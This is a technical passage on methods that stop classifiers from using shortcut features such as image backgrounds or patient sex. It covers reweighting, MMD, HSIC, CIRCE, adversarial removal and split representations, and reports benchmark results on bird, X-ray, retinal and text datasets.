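Satisfying the correct constraint is necessary but not sufficient for ignoring the shortcut. The constraint applies to the distribution of predictions, while counterfactual invariance requires each example's prediction to stay the same when the shortcut feature changes. For example, a classifier might miss the smallest tenth of waterbirds in front of water and the largest tenth in front of land. It would label 90% of waterbirds correctly on either background, so its predictions for them would satisfy the label-conditional constraint. But moving one of the smallest waterbirds from land to water would change the prediction. Detecting this requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the background.

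A constraint can also fail because of gaps in the data. If the training photographs contain only lakes and fields, it may not hold for deserts. Veitch and colleagues add that a common cause of V and X that is missing from the graph can make f(X) independent of V in the data even though V influences f(X). Kaur and colleagues point to unrecorded shortcuts. A network penalised for using the background can still use the camera's watermark. A constant prediction also satisfies every constraint in the table, and too strong a penalty produced one in the MNLI experiment, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

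The stricter requirement does not guarantee the best classifier either. Veitch and colleagues proved that, among counterfactually invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss on data with a different link between V and Y, provided that each label stays as common as in training. When the features cause the label and V is confounded with it, the proof also assumes that the confounder's effect on Y adds to that of the intended features without changing it. But a classifier that is not counterfactually invariant may do even better. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Because sentiment causes the extra detail, an invariant classifier must ignore it, even though it makes reviews more helpful in every data set.

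## Matching representations across shortcut labels

Training a network to satisfy an independence constraint requires a measure of how much the network violates it. Makar and colleagues measure this by comparing the representations of two shortcut groups, such as photographs with water backgrounds and photographs with land backgrounds. Their method reweights the training data so that bird type and background are uncorrelated, then penalises any remaining difference between the groups' representations. The basic version is for cases where the label Y and the shortcut label V each have two values and influence the image but not each other.

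### Rebalancing with weights

Each training example receives the weight

u(y, v) = P(Y = y) · P(V = v) / P(Y = y, V = v).

The numerator is the share this combination would have if label and shortcut were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Half of the 1,000 bird photographs show waterbirds and half have a water background, so the numerator is 0.25 for every combination.

| Combination | Photographs | Weight of each | Total weight |
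|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

After weighting, a rule that uses only the background is right on examples that carry half of the total weight. More generally, a weighted average over the training data is an unbiased estimate of the same average over balanced data. Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor on balanced data uses only the intended features, as long as those features can always be recovered from the image (for example, no fog hides them). With unlimited data, weighting alone would therefore be enough to avoid the shortcut.

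With limited data, weighting makes every estimate noisier, because a few photographs count for a great deal. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

A weighted average over the 1,000 photographs is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 360. For *n* photographs with balanced labels and backgrounds, of which a share *r* are exceptions, the formula reduces to 4*r*(1 − *r*)*n*. With 5% exceptions, 1,000 photographs have an effective sample size of about 190, and with 1%, about 40. Makar and colleagues derive an error bound for weighted training whose main term shrinks with the square root of this effective sample size.

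Reweighting may also fail when a network fits all its training data. With long training, a linear classifier approaches the smallest-weight rule, which requires the same margin from an example with weight 5 as from one with weight 0.56. The example weights affect early training but not the rule it approaches, so a classifier that memorises the exceptions may still rely on the background.

### When a combination is missing

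The weights are defined only if every combination of Y and V occurs in the training data, a condition known as overlap. Suppose the 50 waterbirds on land had all been photographed on water instead. The data would then contain 500 waterbirds on water, none on land, 50 landbirds on water and 450 on land. The formula would give weights of 0.55 for waterbirds on water, 5.5 for landbirds on water and 0.5 for landbirds on land, but would require dividing by zero for waterbirds on land.

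If the designer ignores the empty cell, waterbirds receive half of the weight among images with water backgrounds but none among images with land backgrounds. Bird and background are therefore still correlated after weighting, and predicting the bird from the background alone is correct on 65% of the total weight. The penalty then discourages the network from representing the bird, because that representation differs between the two backgrounds.

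If both kinds of exception are missing, all weights equal 0.5 and the reweighting does nothing. Bird and background are then the same variable in the data, so a representation with no information about one has none about the other. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025) stress in *DISCO* that this limit applies to every method that learns from observed data alone. Separating bird from background then requires new photographs or outside knowledge, such as outlines of the birds.

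### Measuring the distance between two groups

Makar and colleagues compare the groups with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is defined over a class of functions ω of the representation. Each function has an average on the water photographs and an average on the land photographs, and the MMD is the largest difference between these two averages across the class. If the class is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the representation has the same distribution in both groups.

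A kernel makes it possible to compute this maximum without a search. The kernel k is a similarity score for two representations. The common Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−distance²/2γ²), equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how fast it falls. With the subscripts W and L for water and land photographs, the estimate is

MMD² = average k(φ_W, φ_W′) + average k(φ_L, φ_L′) − 2 × average k(φ_W, φ_L).

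Each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights u. If water photographs resemble one another more than they resemble land photographs, the estimate is positive. The full objective is

Σ u(y, v) × log-loss of h(φ(x)) on y + λ × weighted MMD².

A simpler penalty could compare the groups' average representations, or their covariance with V, but it would miss other kinds of differences. Suppose one coordinate of φ is +1 or −1 with equal probability on water, and +3 or −3 on land. Its average is zero in both groups, but a later layer can compute its absolute value, which always identifies the background. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated this situation for gene-expression data, with a condition that changed the variance of 150 genes but not their mean. A covariance penalty failed at every strength, and adding a kernel penalty solved the problem. The kernel has to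 be *characteristic*, as the Gaussian kernel is. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) defines a characteristic kernel as one that gives every distribution a distinct average in the kernel's feature space.

The example weights matter as much in the penalty as in the loss. For example, one representation could take one value for waterbirds and another for landbirds, and a second could take one value for water backgrounds and another for land backgrounds. If the two values in each representation are one bandwidth apart, then k = 0.61.

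| Representation | MMD² without weights | MMD² with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 0.50 | 0 |
| Background only | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Without weights, the penalty on the bird is almost two-thirds as large as the penalty on the background. The weights remove this conflict, which limited accuracy to 60% in the previous section.

The bandwidth has to suit the scale of the representation. If the network shrinks φ tenfold, the penalty on the background-only representation drops from 0.79 to 0.01, even though φ still contains the same information and the last layer can undo the shrinking by multiplying its weights by ten. Setting the bandwidth from the typical distance between representations, and updating it during training, prevents this.

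### What a small distance guarantees

Let τ be the MMD between the two groups on balanced data. Makar and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the balanced loss by less than 2τ on any data set in which only the link between Y and V has changed.

The proof starts from the fact that such a change alters only how often each bird appears on each background, so the average loss can change only if the loss for one kind of bird differs between backgrounds. For example, if the log-loss averages 0.1 where bird and background match and 0.5 where they do not, it averages 0.30 on balanced data and 0.46 on the inverted set. The MMD is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function in a given class, and the theorem assumes that the loss, taken separately for each label, belongs to this class. A very small MMD therefore rules out a gap as large as the one between 0.1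 and 0.5.

The theorem also requires that φ determine Y. Without this condition, a representation can be independent of the shortcut label overall but still depend on it given Y. For example, in balanced data, a representation that records only whether bird and background match has the same distribution on both backgrounds, but knowing the bird's type as well reveals the background. If φ determines Y, overall independence on balanced data implies independence conditional on Y.

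In practice, a designer cannot calculate 2τ, because the kernel estimate covers only functions up to a fixed size. If the loss is ten times that size, the guarantee is ten times weaker, and for a trained network this factor is unknown. The theorem explains why lowering the MMD protects against a changed correlation, but it does not predict the resulting accuracy.

In a linear classifier, the penalty limits the weight on the shortcut. Let the bird coordinate be +1 or −1 with weight *a*, and the background coordinate +10 or −10 with weight *b*. On balanced data, the average inputs for water and land differ by 20 in the background coordinate and by 0 in the bird coordinate, so the average scores differ by 20*b*. Keeping the MMD at or below τ limits this difference to τ, so |*b*| ≤ τ/20, while *a* remains free. For any linear classifier, if Δ is the difference between the two groups' average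 inputs, the component of the weight vector along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖, so the limit is tighter when the shortcut shifts the average input more.

On the unweighted photographs, the bird coordinate averages 0.8 on water and −0.8 on land, so the limit applies to 1.6*a* + 20*b* instead. Setting τ = 0 then forces *b* = −0.08*a*, which makes the classifier use the background in reverse and give a waterbird a score of 0.2*a* on water and 1.8*a* on land. Makar and colleagues prove more generally that, on correlated data, an unweighted penalty that is too strict rules out the best shortcut-free classifier.

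The penalty can even help when bird and background are uncorrelated to begin with. A finite sample always contains accidental patterns, and a network can use details of the background to fit them. Makar and colleagues measure this capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Suppose the length of the weight vector is at most A, and inputs extend at most B_s along the shortcut direction and B_r in the remaining directions. The complexity of the linear classifiers is then at most

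A√(B_r² + B_s²)/√*n* without the penalty, and (A·B_r + τB_s/‖Δ‖)/√*n* with it.

If τ is 0 and backgrounds fill most of each picture, so that B_s is three times B_r, the first bound is 3.2 times the second. Training without the penalty would then need ten times as many photographs to reach the same bound. Both are upper bounds, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how many photographs the penalty saves. The penalty doesn't reduce accuracy here, because the best classifier on balanced data already satisfies the constraint.

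*From Objectives to What Models Learn* finds that, in the model described earlier, an MMD penalty with a finite λ can push the shortcut's weight to exactly zero, whereas the environment-based penalty V-REx only shrinks it. This is because the MMD penalty has a term of the same low order as the training loss. The model keeps the intended feature if that feature predicts the label strongly relative to how much it varies between the groups. Small two-layer and deeper networks behaved in broadly the same way, although these tests compared environments rather than shortcut labels.

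### Birds, X-rays and the share of each ingredient

In 2022 Makar and colleagues tested the method on pictures of gulls and warblers pasted onto water and land backgrounds, with 1% of the labels deliberately wrong. They fine-tuned a standard image network, ResNet-50, in 20 simulations and measured its performance on test sets with many different correlations between bird type and background.

When bird and background were uncorrelated in training, the networks with the MMD penalty outperformed the others at every test correlation, which is consistent with the complexity argument. When 90% of the training backgrounds matched the bird, the full method did best, and its lead grew as the test correlation moved away from the training correlation. Among the networks without an MMD penalty, the weighted one did best. The network trained with a strict penalty but no weights performed fairly consistently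 across test sets, but poorly on all of them.

For these results, the researchers selected the backgrounds by hand because many of the original pictures were ambiguous, such as one of a small pond that mostly reflected trees. With the original backgrounds, the advantage remained on correlated data but disappeared on uncorrelated data.

Their other experiment used real chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. The task was to distinguish scans showing pneumonia from scans with no findings, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers left out most women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had the disease and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test set, half of the women and half of the men had it. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five simulations, with standard errors in brackets. The AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks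 a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

| Training method | Shifted test set | Same correlation as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| Weighting alone | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| MMD penalty without weights | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Label-conditional MMD penalty | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |
| V-REx | 0.57 (0.036) | 0.60 (0.038) |
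| Weighting and weighted MMD penalty | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |

Under shift, weighting alone gained 0.07 over the plain network, the unweighted penalty gained 0.08, and the combination gained 0.13. The two smaller gains are only slightly larger than the plain network's standard error. The combination's lead over either method alone is better established, at three or more standard errors. Without the weights, the penalised network lost about 0.10 on patients like those in training (right-hand column).

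The plain network is a weak baseline, though. The stated proportions imply that women make up 75% of the training patients with pneumonia and under 4% of those without. Ranking patients by sex alone would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.86 on data like the training data, but the plain network reached only 0.71. It had not learned the shortcut well, so its results are weak evidence of how much harm the shortcut does. The full method also did not remove the shortcut completely. A classifier that satisfied the label-conditional constraint would have the same AUROC on both test sets, but the full method's AUROC fell from 0.85 on one to 0.75 on the other.

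In a later benchmark, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) separated the effect of rebalancing from that of the penalty. They trained networks on three data sets in which label and shortcut agreed 95% of the time. The networks classified handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut; detected fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, with sex as the shortcut; and detected deposits in retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. To rebalance, Müller and Berens sampled rare combinations of label and shortcut more often. For the penalty, they split the representation into one part for the task and one for the shortcut, and penalised the distance correlation between the two, which is zero only if they are independent. The figures are AUROCs, in per cent, on inverted test sets.

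| Training method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing alone | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Distance-correlation penalty alone | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Both | 98 | 85 | 98 |

On the X-rays, almost all of the improvement came from rebalancing, and the penalty alone had almost no effect. The reason is probably the one Makar and colleagues give for their weights. If sex and disease agree in 95% of the training data, the part of the representation that predicts sex well must be correlated with the part that predicts disease well, so the penalty conflicts with the task until the designer rebalances the data.

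The penalty affects the representation more than the AUROC shows. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still recover the shortcut from the task part with accuracies of 84%, 67% and 80% on balanced data. With both rebalancing and the penalty, the accuracies fell to 52%, 54% and 55%, close to chance. Rebalancing alone may be enough for someone who only wants a good classifier for these X-rays, but there is reason to add the penalty if the representation will be reused or the last layer must have no access to the patient's sex.

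Müller and Berens also tried an MMD penalty and got poor results. Unlike the penalty of Makar and colleagues, theirs compared the distribution of the task part with that of the shortcut part. If one part were an exact copy of the other, the two distributions would be identical, so a low value of this MMD does not indicate independence.

### Three photographs in a batch

The label-conditional constraint needs no weights. Its MMD version computes one distance among waterbirds and another among landbirds, and adds their squares. In theory, the constraint and the weighted penalty suit the bird photographs equally well, but the constraint did worse in both 2022 experiments.

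Makar and colleagues suspect that small batches are responsible. Networks train on one batch of examples at a time, and the penalty is calculated from that batch. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the photographs, so a batch of 64 contains about three of them, and about one batch in 27 contains none. An average over three pictures is a poor estimate of the average over all waterbirds on land. In a follow-up test on the birds, the label-conditional version had much lower accuracy than the weighted one at a batch size of 16, and its AUROC varied more at every batch size.

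The shortage also affects the weighted penalty. In a batch of 64, the three landbirds on water carry as much weight as the 29 waterbirds on water. The weighted penalty's advantage comes from averaging before squaring. If *d*₁ is the difference between backgrounds among waterbirds and *d*₀ is the difference among landbirds, the weighted penalty measures the squared size of (*d*₁ + *d*₀)/2, while the label-conditional penalty adds the squared sizes of *d*₁ and *d*₀. When the background shifts the representation equally for both birds, independent sampling errors partly cancel in the average, so their contribution relative to the real difference is half as large as in the label-conditional penalty.

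A designer who prefers the label-conditional version can use larger batches, or fill each batch with 16 photographs from every combination. Both options give the averages for rare combinations more examples, but the second also shows the network each rare photograph nine times as often as each common one, so the network may memorise the rare ones.

Sampling error also harms the intended feature. In a noisy estimate, the groups differ by accident in every direction, including the one that encodes the bird, and a strong penalty suppresses all these differences. In the controlled tests of *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, penalties began to damage the intended features at a lower λ with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192.

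### Shortcut labels with many values

The MMD compares two groups, so for a shortcut label with *m* values, Makar and colleagues suggest one term per pair of values. This gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 terms, or 45 for ten camera models and 4,950 for a hundred hospitals. A continuous shortcut, such as the patient's age, has no groups unless the designer divides it into bands.

Their alternative is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which needs only a similarity score for the values of V. HSIC uses two tables covering every pair of examples, one for the similarity of their representations and one for the similarity of their ages. It centres each table by subtracting the row and column averages, multiplies the tables entry by entry, and takes the mean. The result is large if patients of similar age also have similar representations. With characteristic kernels, the population value is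 zero only when φ and V are independent. For a two-valued V, HSIC is the squared MMD multiplied by a constant.

HSIC measures overall independence, so it has the same problem as the unweighted MMD when V and Y are correlated. Weights would solve this, but for a continuous V they require an estimate of how likely each age is given the diagnosis, and errors in that estimate affect every weight. A measure of independence conditional on the label does not need weights.

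The classical measure of this kind is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the residuals after regressing each of two variables on Y. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) describes the kernel versions as the same procedure with richer regressions and a kernel measure in place of the correlation, so that with enough data they detect any dependence. These measures are hard to use in training because φ changes at every step. Regressing φ on Y again for each batch, with only a few dozen examples, leads to the same shortage of data that made the label-conditional MMD unreliable.

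Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) showed in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* how to leave φ out of the regression. Their measure, the Conditional Independence Regression Covariance (CIRCE), relies on a theorem that only one of the two variables needs to be regressed on Y. They regress features of V on Y before training starts, using a separate set of examples, and then penalise the dependence between φ and the residuals in each batch.

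The bird photographs show why this works. Code water as 1 and land as 0. The average is 0.9 among waterbirds and 0.1 among landbirds, so the residuals are:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Landbird | +0.9 | −0.1 |

Among the waterbirds, 450 residuals of +0.1 cancel 50 of −0.9, and the landbirds' residuals cancel in the same way. A representation of the bird alone is therefore uncorrelated with the residuals, even though bird and background are strongly correlated, while a representation of the background has a covariance of 0.09 with them. The full measure also multiplies the residuals by features of Y, so it detects a shortcut whose effects on the two kinds of bird would otherwise cancel.

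The regression can use thousands of examples, and the batch is needed only to estimate a single covariance. The error in that estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. The regression error shrinks more slowly. Under favourable conditions, halving it takes sixteen times as many examples. HSCIC, an earlier kernel measure of conditional dependence, needs three times as many regressions, two of which must be rerun for every batch.

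Kavak and colleagues use a conditional form of distance correlation. It compares distances between predictions with distances between shortcut values, among examples whose labels are close. Calculating it directly needs memory that grows with the cube of the batch size. They rearrange the sums so that memory grows with the square, and call the resulting method sDISCO. sDISCO works with continuous labels and shortcuts, and with several shortcuts at once.

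Their tests are the broadest recent comparison of these penalties. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes, for Waterbirds, for recognising sex in portraits with skin tone as the shortcut, and for recognising face direction with light position as the shortcut. It gives worst-group accuracy for MNLI, the sentence-pair task with negation as the shortcut. Group DRO uses the shortcut labels without an independence penalty, by training on whichever combination of label and shortcut currently has the highest loss.

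| Method | Waterbirds | Portraits | Face direction | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of V | 73.0% | 74.4% | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.5% | 84.0% | – | 75.5% |
| Label-conditional MMD | 85.3% | 82.4% | – | 62.7% |
| HSCIC | 85.3% | 74.8% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| CIRCE | 89.4% | 82.2% | 68.1% | 51.6% |
| sDISCO | 87.4% | 85.0% | 77.0% | 76.0% |

No penalty performs best on every task. CIRCE scores highest on Waterbirds but lower than the unpenalised network on MNLI, where its results also varied by about 7 points between runs. The label-conditional MMD gains 12 points on Waterbirds and about one on MNLI. On the three tasks with two-valued shortcuts, sDISCO is only about one point better than Group DRO, which uses the same labels more simply, so a penalty seems to offer little extra benefit on those tasks.

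The case for the newer criteria is stronger where the shortcut is continuous. The light's position has two continuous coordinates, which neither Group DRO nor the MMD can use unless they are divided into bands. sDISCO gained 16 points on this task, but a network trained on unbiased data reached 97.6%, 20 points higher than sDISCO. Kavak and colleagues were testing their own method, though they gave most competitors a wider range of settings to choose from. They selected the settings for these image tasks on unbiased validation data, which a designer may not have. They also did not include the weighted MMD penalty of Makar and colleagues.

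## Adversarial penalties and split representations

The penalties in the previous section measure dependence with a fixed formula. Adversarial removal bases its penalty on a trained classifier instead. If a classifier can predict a photograph's background from φ(X), then φ(X) carries information about the background. Training adjusts a second classifier, the *adversary*, to predict V from φ(X) as accurately as possible, while adjusting the *encoder*, the layers that compute φ, to make those predictions worse.

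### Training against a second classifier

Let g be the adversary and L the log-loss. The adversary minimises L(g(φ(X)), V), while the encoder and the last layer h minimise

L(h(φ(X)), Y) − λ × L(g(φ(X)), V).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's total falls when the adversary's loss rises. For the best possible adversary, that loss equals the uncertainty about V that remains given φ. Raising it lowers the *mutual information* between φ and V, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is zero only when the two are independent. If φ carries no information about V and both backgrounds are equally common, the best adversary gives each a probability of 50%, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

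In the 1,000 bird photographs, a representation of the bird alone lets the adversary predict the background with 90% confidence, for a loss of 0.33. The encoder can raise this loss to 0.69 only by losing information about the bird or using the background in reverse. A plain adversary therefore enforces overall independence, which limits accuracy to 60% in these data. A designer can avoid this limit by rebalancing the data or by giving the adversary the label Y as a second input. With Y as an input, φ helps the adversary only if it carries information about the background that Y does not, so the penalty enforces label-conditional independence.

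*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) showed how to train the encoder and the adversary with ordinary gradient descent. A *gradient reversal layer*, which has no weights of its own, sits between φ and the adversary. It passes φ on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradients of the adversary's loss by −λ in the backward pass. The updates therefore move the adversary's weights to lower its loss and the encoder's weights to raise it. According to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the procedure converges to a saddle point, which is a minimum of the objective for the encoder and the last layer and a maximum for the adversary. Both papers used the method with environment labels to adapt a classifier from a labelled data source to an unlabelled one.

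### Why the training is unstable

Suppose the encoder represents water as +1 and land as −1, and the adversary has learned this code. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss far above 0.69 by swapping the two values. The adversary is then wrong about almost every photograph, although φ contains exactly as much information about the background as before. Once the adversary learns the new code, the encoder can swap the values back.

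The same circling occurs in a model with two numbers, *x* and *y*. The encoder changes *x* to lower the product *xy*, and the adversary changes *y* to raise it. The balance point is *x* = *y* = 0. With a step size of η, *x* becomes *x* − η*y* and *y* becomes *y* + η*x*, so *x*² + *y*² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. The pair circles the balance point and slowly moves away from it.

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed the real procedure in the neighbourhood of such a balance point, where there is also some pull towards it. If the pull has strength *a* and the rotation has speed *b*, with *b* greater than *a*, their result limits the learning rate to

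2*a* / (*b*² − *a*²).

For *a* = 1, the limit is about 0.02 when *b* = 10 and 0.0002 when *b* = 100. They replaced gradient descent with a Runge–Kutta method, which computes the gradients, takes a trial step, computes them again and moves by the average. In their 2022 test on recognising real objects after training on synthetic images, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% and took less than twice as long. Among the standard optimisers in their digit experiments, plain gradient descent was the most stable. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, was the least stable and diverged at learning rates above 0.001.

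The reversed gradient can also be too small or too large. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) notes that this objective is vulnerable to vanishing gradients. If the adversary gives the correct background a probability of 99.9%, its loss is almost flat, so the encoder receives very little signal just when the background is easiest to read. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a speech synthesis paper, cites earlier work in which an outlier could produce a gradient large enough to destabilise training. The remedy there was to cap the gradient's size.

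### What a fresh classifier recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used tweets to test whether a shortcut is gone when an adversary performs no better than chance. Their small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The attribute to remove was the author's race (inferred from location and wording), gender or age group. The researchers balanced the data so that each attribute was unrelated to the task label.

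After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, using the same design and data as the adversary. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, and the new classifier's was 56.0%. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in all four settings, where chance is 50%.

| Task and attribute | Recovery without adversary | Recovery after adversarial training | Change in task accuracy |
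|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% to 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% to 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% to 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% to 72.5% |

The adversary removed about half of the recoverable information about race in the first two settings, measured as accuracy above chance, and much less of the information about gender and age. On tweets the encoder had not seen, recovery of race in the sentiment task rose to 59.7%. New classifiers also beat chance on the training tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not just memorised a way to clean its training examples.

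One likely reason for the gap is that the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current weights, as in the example of the swapped codes, while the new classifier can train on a fixed encoder's output for as long as necessary. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Elazar and Goldberg also tried restarting the adversary at intervals, and training it alone for a while before reversing its gradients, and neither helped. Their analysis suggests that rare words contribute. Tweets for which the new classifiers consistently identified the writer's race contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers were split, and training seldom updates the encoder's representation of a rare word.

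Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8% and of gender to 54.1%, but no setting worked best in every case, and none lowered recovery to 50%. With λ = 5, sentiment accuracy stayed at chance, and with ten adversaries the main task could not be trained. When the researchers made race and sentiment correlated in the training data, a new classifier recovered race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. In this setting, larger adversaries and larger values of λ increased the leakage.

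These were small networks from 2018, but later results on images are similar. In 2026 Müller and Berens trained convolutional networks against an adversary on the three data sets described in the previous section: digits with line thickness as the shortcut, chest X-rays with the patient's sex, and retinal scans with an image filter. On balanced test images, a simple classifier still recovered the shortcut from φ with an accuracy of 59% for the digits, 69% for the X-rays and 76% for the retinal scans.

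### Storing the shortcut in a separate part

A split representation keeps the shortcut but confines it. The encoder's output has two parts, φ = (φ_Y, φ_V). One last layer predicts the label from φ_Y, and another predicts the shortcut label from φ_V. In the version that Müller and Berens tested, training minimises

½ [loss of predicting Y from φ_Y + loss of predicting V from φ_V] + λ × D(φ_Y, φ_V),

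where D measures the dependence between the two parts. The prediction of V forces φ_V to hold the shortcut. If V can be computed from φ_V, and φ_Y is independent of φ_V, then φ_Y is independent of V as well. Without D, nothing would keep the background out of φ_Y.

This penalty has the same problem as the plain adversary when Y and V are correlated. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves that if Y and V share any information, forcing the two parts to be independent leaves at least one part unable to determine its own label. The conflict described earlier for sex and disease on chest X-rays is an example of this.

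Funke and colleagues analysed a linear model that had to predict two quantities, each from its own part of the representation. The quantities had a correlation of 0.8, and each was measured with some noise.

| Requirement on the two parts | Variance explained, training correlation | Variance explained, no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent overall | 69.8% | 65.0% |
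| Independent given either quantity | 90.9% | 90.9% |

When overall independence was required, the best model predicted the first quantity as 1.07 times its own measurement minus 0.46 times the other measurement. It gave the correlated quantity a negative weight, as classifiers trained under the wrong constraint did with backgrounds. Requiring conditional independence instead gave each prediction a weight of 1 on its own measurement and 0 on the other.

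To enforce the conditional requirement in a network, Funke and colleagues shuffle one part of the representation among the examples in a batch that share a label. A discriminator learns to distinguish real pairs of parts from shuffled ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Funke and colleagues tested this on CelebA portraits in which most men smiled and most women did not. The network failed on 49% of the rare non-smiling men without the conditional penalty and 25% with it. The shuffling works only for discrete labels, so it can't handle a continuous shortcut such as age.

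### Two measures of dependence and what they cost

*Distance correlation* compares the distances between examples in one part with the distances between the same examples in the other. For a batch of N examples, it takes three steps:

1. Compute the distance between every two examples in φ_Y, which gives an N × N table, and do the same in φ_V.
2. Centre the tables, multiply them entry by entry and average the products, as for HSIC. The square root of the result is the distance covariance, dCov(φ_Y, φ_V).
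3. Divide by √(dCov(φ_Y, φ_Y) × dCov(φ_V, φ_V)).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and with unlimited data it is zero only if the parts are independent. Shrinking φ doesn't change it, so the designer has no bandwidth to set. The computation grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 256 needs two tables of 65,536 entries, which take little computation compared with the encoder, and there is no additional network to train.

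*Mutual information neural estimation*, or MINE, trains a network T to estimate the mutual information between the parts. T takes a pair (φ_Y, φ_V) and returns a number. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a study of robot manipulation, describes T as a classifier that separates real pairs from pairs made by shuffling one member within the batch. The estimate is

average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs),

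and T learns to make it as large as possible. If the parts are independent, real and shuffled pairs look the same, and T can do no better than zero. If both parts record the same fair coin flip, T can return a very low number whenever they differ. Half of the shuffled pairs agree, so the estimate becomes ln 2, which is the true value.

*MINE* (2018) introduced the method and proved that the estimate, with exact averages, never exceeds the true mutual information. A method that minimises dependence needs an upper bound instead, because lowering a lower bound need not lower the quantity itself, as Funke and colleagues point out. A small estimate may only mean that T is too weak to find the dependence. An adversary at 49% can mislead for the same reason. Estimates from samples are not even guaranteed to be lower bounds, because the logarithm of a sample average is biased, as *Neural Mutual Information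 Estimation for Channel Coding* (2020) explains. A running average over batches reduces this bias.

The remedy for a weak T is to train it more, which makes MINE slow. Müller and Berens updated T on many further batches after each encoder update. On the digits, training took 501 minutes with MINE, 6 with distance correlation and 1 without a penalty.

### Ten methods on three data sets

Müller and Berens compared these penalties, adversarial training and an MMD penalty, each with and without rebalancing. They used a small convolutional network for the digits and ResNet-18, a standard image network, without pretraining for the two medical data sets. The encoder output only four numbers, two for each part. They trained each method five times, holding out a different fifth of the data for validation each time, and never split a patient's images between training and validation.

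They tested each method on the dataset's original test set, a balanced set, and an inverted set in which 95% of the examples come from the combinations that were rare in training. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs in brackets.

| Method | Digits, inverted | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Retinal scans, balanced | Retinal scans, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
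| No penalty | 88 (3) | 79 (1) | 46 (4) | 92 (5) | 74 (15) |
| Rebalancing alone | 97 (0) | 88 (2) | 84 (5) | 96 (3) | 90 (9) |
| Adversary | 96 (1) | 83 (1) | 64 (4) | 97 (2) | 93 (5) |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 96 (1) | 85 (1) | 72 (9) | 97 (1) | 92 (4) |
| Distance correlation | 92 (1) | 79 (3) | 49 (9) | 95 (2) | 88 (5) |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 (0) | 88 (1) | 85 (4) | 99 (0) | 98 (0) |
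| MINE | 98 (1) | 88 (1) | 85 (3) | 97 (1) | 97 (1) |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 (1) | 86 (1) | 84 (3) | 98 (1) | 97 (2) |
| MMD between the parts | 91 (1) | 74 (2) | 49 (4) | 94 (1) | 82 (3) |
| MMD between the parts, rebalanced | 97 (1) | 82 (1) | 77 (3) | 97 (1) | 93 (4) |

Most of this would not have shown up on the original test sets. On the X-rays, each method's average was the same on the original set as on the balanced one, and on the original retinal scans, which have no filter, every method scored 98 or 99.

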